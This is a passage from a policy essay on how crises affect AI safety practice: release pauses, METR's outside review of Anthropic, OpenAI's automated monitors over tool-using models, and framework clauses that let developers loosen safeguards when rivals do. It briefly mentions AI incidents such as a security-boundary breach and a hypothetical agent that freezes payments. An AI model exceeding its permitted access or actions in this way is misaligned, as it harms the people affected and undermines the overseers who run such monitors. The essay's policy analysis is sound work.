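Testing before release delays sales more than it delays research. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so it may lose revenue without falling behind its competitors. Security agencies also favor some tests for their own reasons. The June executive order had the NSA examine models' hacking ability, and a foreign attack would probably lead to more testing of that kind. After a rival's advance, a developer can shorten its tests, and its competitors will see the earlier release date without knowing what the testers skipped.

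Competition has already limited what an outside evaluator could publish more than what it could see. In autumn 2026, METR used extensive unpublished data to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could speed up other developers.

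METR's access still let outsiders learn how close Anthropic had come to a threshold in its policy, which they could not have known from the public report alone. In August Anthropic had reported signs that its progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2, and its policy calls for stronger precautions at a factor of 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

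Openness can also embarrass a company. On the day METR published its findings, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's doubled speed with Amodei's appeals for a slowdown.

If a crisis makes developers more afraid of helping their rivals, they will probably publish less. Evaluators who keep developers' information confidential can still do their work, and may become more important. For example, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a risk report covers models past the threshold and the public version leaves out what a reader would need to judge the risk.

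### Limits on autonomous use and the pull of military urgency

Limits on what a model may do without human approval address the failure at Hugging Face most directly, but they take a lot of resources to enforce. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its most capable models whenever the models use tools in training or tests. If the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. A rival that skipped monitoring could use that power for research without outsiders noticing.

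OpenAI delayed only some of its work. It paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The breach was only one of the reasons. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's own rules call for a halt to development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls.

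A foreign attack would increase the pressure to loosen limits on AI autonomy, because defenders who must approve each step may be too slow against an automated attacker. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China was already lowering safety standards for military AI. In older fields, engineers start with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. The strictest class of safety equipment, for example, may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers instead test for general abilities and dangerous behaviour, without stating how often a model may fail in a particular military job.

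Khlaaf and West think officials accept this because they treat rapid adoption as a sign of national strength. Khlaaf and West expect rapid adoption to backfire, since commercial models give an enemy new ways to break into military systems. They also fear that low military standards will lead to lower civilian standards.

They think an arms race need not have this effect. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed formal methods for setting risk limits. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power. But that limit was for civilian power stations, while the American weapons programme produced the Castle Bravo accident. This contrast supports their claim about military urgency better than the Starr example does.

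The paper examines language and procedures and does not measure failures, so it can't show how much the race has reduced safety. It also expresses doubt that AI has much military value, which events since 2025 have made outdated. But more capable models can cause more damage when they fail, so the case for a stated limit has become stronger. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models also fits the argument.

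### Clauses about what rivals do

Developers' safety frameworks set out which precautions the developers will take as their models become more capable. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, some of these precautions depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its own requirements for a type of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model that poses that risk without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

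Suppose Halden has the same clause. In the first weeks after its agent freezes the payments, the clause probably has no effect, since Halden would look terrible if it announced weaker safeguards. In week six, its main rival releases a model with few protections, and by the fourth month Halden's engineers have tested the model and confirmed this. By then the rival has already raised the risk for everyone, so Halden can argue that relaxing its own rules adds little. The more reckless the rival has been, the easier that argument is to make. Press coverage has also faded, so announcing weaker safeguards does less damage to Halden's reputation.

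If Halden's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 80%, Halden could now go down to 85%. If a third developer then released a model that stopped only 60%, Halden could justify another reduction, so its minimum depends on the least careful developer. Two companies with this clause can't lower each other's safeguards, because neither may fall below the other. A developer without the clause has to go first. A crisis might lead regulators to close such a developer, but it might also lead a frightened government to create one by starting a crash programme with few safeguards.

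OpenAI's executives make the final decision without needing any outsider's agreement, although its board can reverse it. After its own accident in 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards and promised to revise the framework.

Anthropic's rules changed more. Its first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if others did not make similar ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety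 restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in binding the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the industry, about which it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to go further in some cases:

- If it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
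- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

An accident at a competitor could release Anthropic from a promise, because it would be evidence that not every competitor has the risk under control. If the accident ruined the only close competitor, Anthropic would have a clear lead and would have to be more careful. A competitor's sudden advance would end that duty. In the most likely situation, where several competitors are close and everyone's safeguards are doubtful, none of the clauses requires a delay. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Its training delay in November looks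 like an example, since Amodei had said leading American developers were only a few months apart.

Under the two texts, if nobody can prove anything about a rival, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place but Anthropic's stronger precautions never begin. This difference matters after a crisis, when good evidence is scarce and companies have more reason to hide their near misses.

Anthropic's older policy had a different fault. Williams and Freund explain that a company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has a reason not to admit reaching it. In a stock-market filing on November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, based on the models it expected to build. This may have been easier to declare because doing so no longer triggered an automatic pause. The company also plans a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes'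 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### How long people pay attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. Experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it, until a dramatic event causes alarm and a burst of confidence that the country can fix it. People then learn what a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Many lose interest, and another issue replaces it. Downs thought this was most likely for problems that do not hurt most people directly and that arise from arrangements many people benefit from. AI fits that description fairly well. But he also thought a problem must keep producing exciting news to hold the public's attention, and AI does that far better than most problems.

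In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster can push an issue up the agenda, but that policy change depends heavily on whether an organised group already has proposals to promote. Earthquake scientists and engineers were such a group. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, after which Congress concentrated on relief for victims.

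The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how a crisis can produce a costly safety measure. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for spills when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The act phased in a requirement for expensive double hulls on tankers carrying oil to American ports, whatever flag they flew, so shipping companies on those routes could not undercut one another indefinitely with cheaper single-hulled ships. The last deadlines fell in 2015, long after the spill had left the news.

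Private caution fades if nothing supports it. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher found that purchases of American flood insurance jumped in the year after a flood and then fell back to their old level over roughly nine years.

No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for AI incidents. The events of 2026 would be hard to use because OpenAI disclosed new incidents before attention to the Hugging Face breach had faded, and the elections and faster AI progress also kept AI in the news. A researcher could count news stories, congressional hearings and bills after each incident, but would have to separate these influences. Until someone does, nine years is a poor guide to AI, where a developer may release several generations of models in a single year.

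### What remains when attention fades

A company can withdraw a pledge whenever its leaders change their minds. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted two years and five months. Governments can end informal promises almost as easily. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which had no treaty behind it, lasted less than three years, and the pause in gain-of-function funding lasted just over three years.

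A law is harder to undo because its opponents need a majority, and in the United States usually the president's signature too. A standing body has staff who know the subject and defend their work after news coverage fades. A budget gives contractors, laboratories and local politicians something to lose if it ends. Downs observed that programmes set up during a period of alarm usually survive it.

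Pledges can have a lasting effect if legislators copy them into law in time. Williams and Freund write that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which names the Californian and European rules it is meant to satisfy. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also contains practices that OpenAI (2026) described as going beyond current law, and the company can change those more freely. Legislators can also weaken laws, as Congress did when it exempted two versions of the 737 MAX from a deadline it had set.

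Racing programmes last for the same reasons. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA, a product of the Sputnik scare, still exists as DARPA. The United States kept building missiles after the missile gap proved imaginary, and kept its new germ laboratories after the FBI blamed the anthrax letters on an American scientist.

A crisis favours whichever side gets its measures into law first, whether those measures slow developers or speed them up. Suppose that, after Halden's accident, developers pledge to wait 60 days before using a new model in their research, while Congress gives a national AI programme $20 billion over five years. At first the slowing and speeding effects might roughly cancel out. Eighteen months later, one developer drops the pledge and the others follow, but the programme still has three and a half years of funding and several thousand employees. The programme would therefore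 affect developers for much longer than the pledge did.
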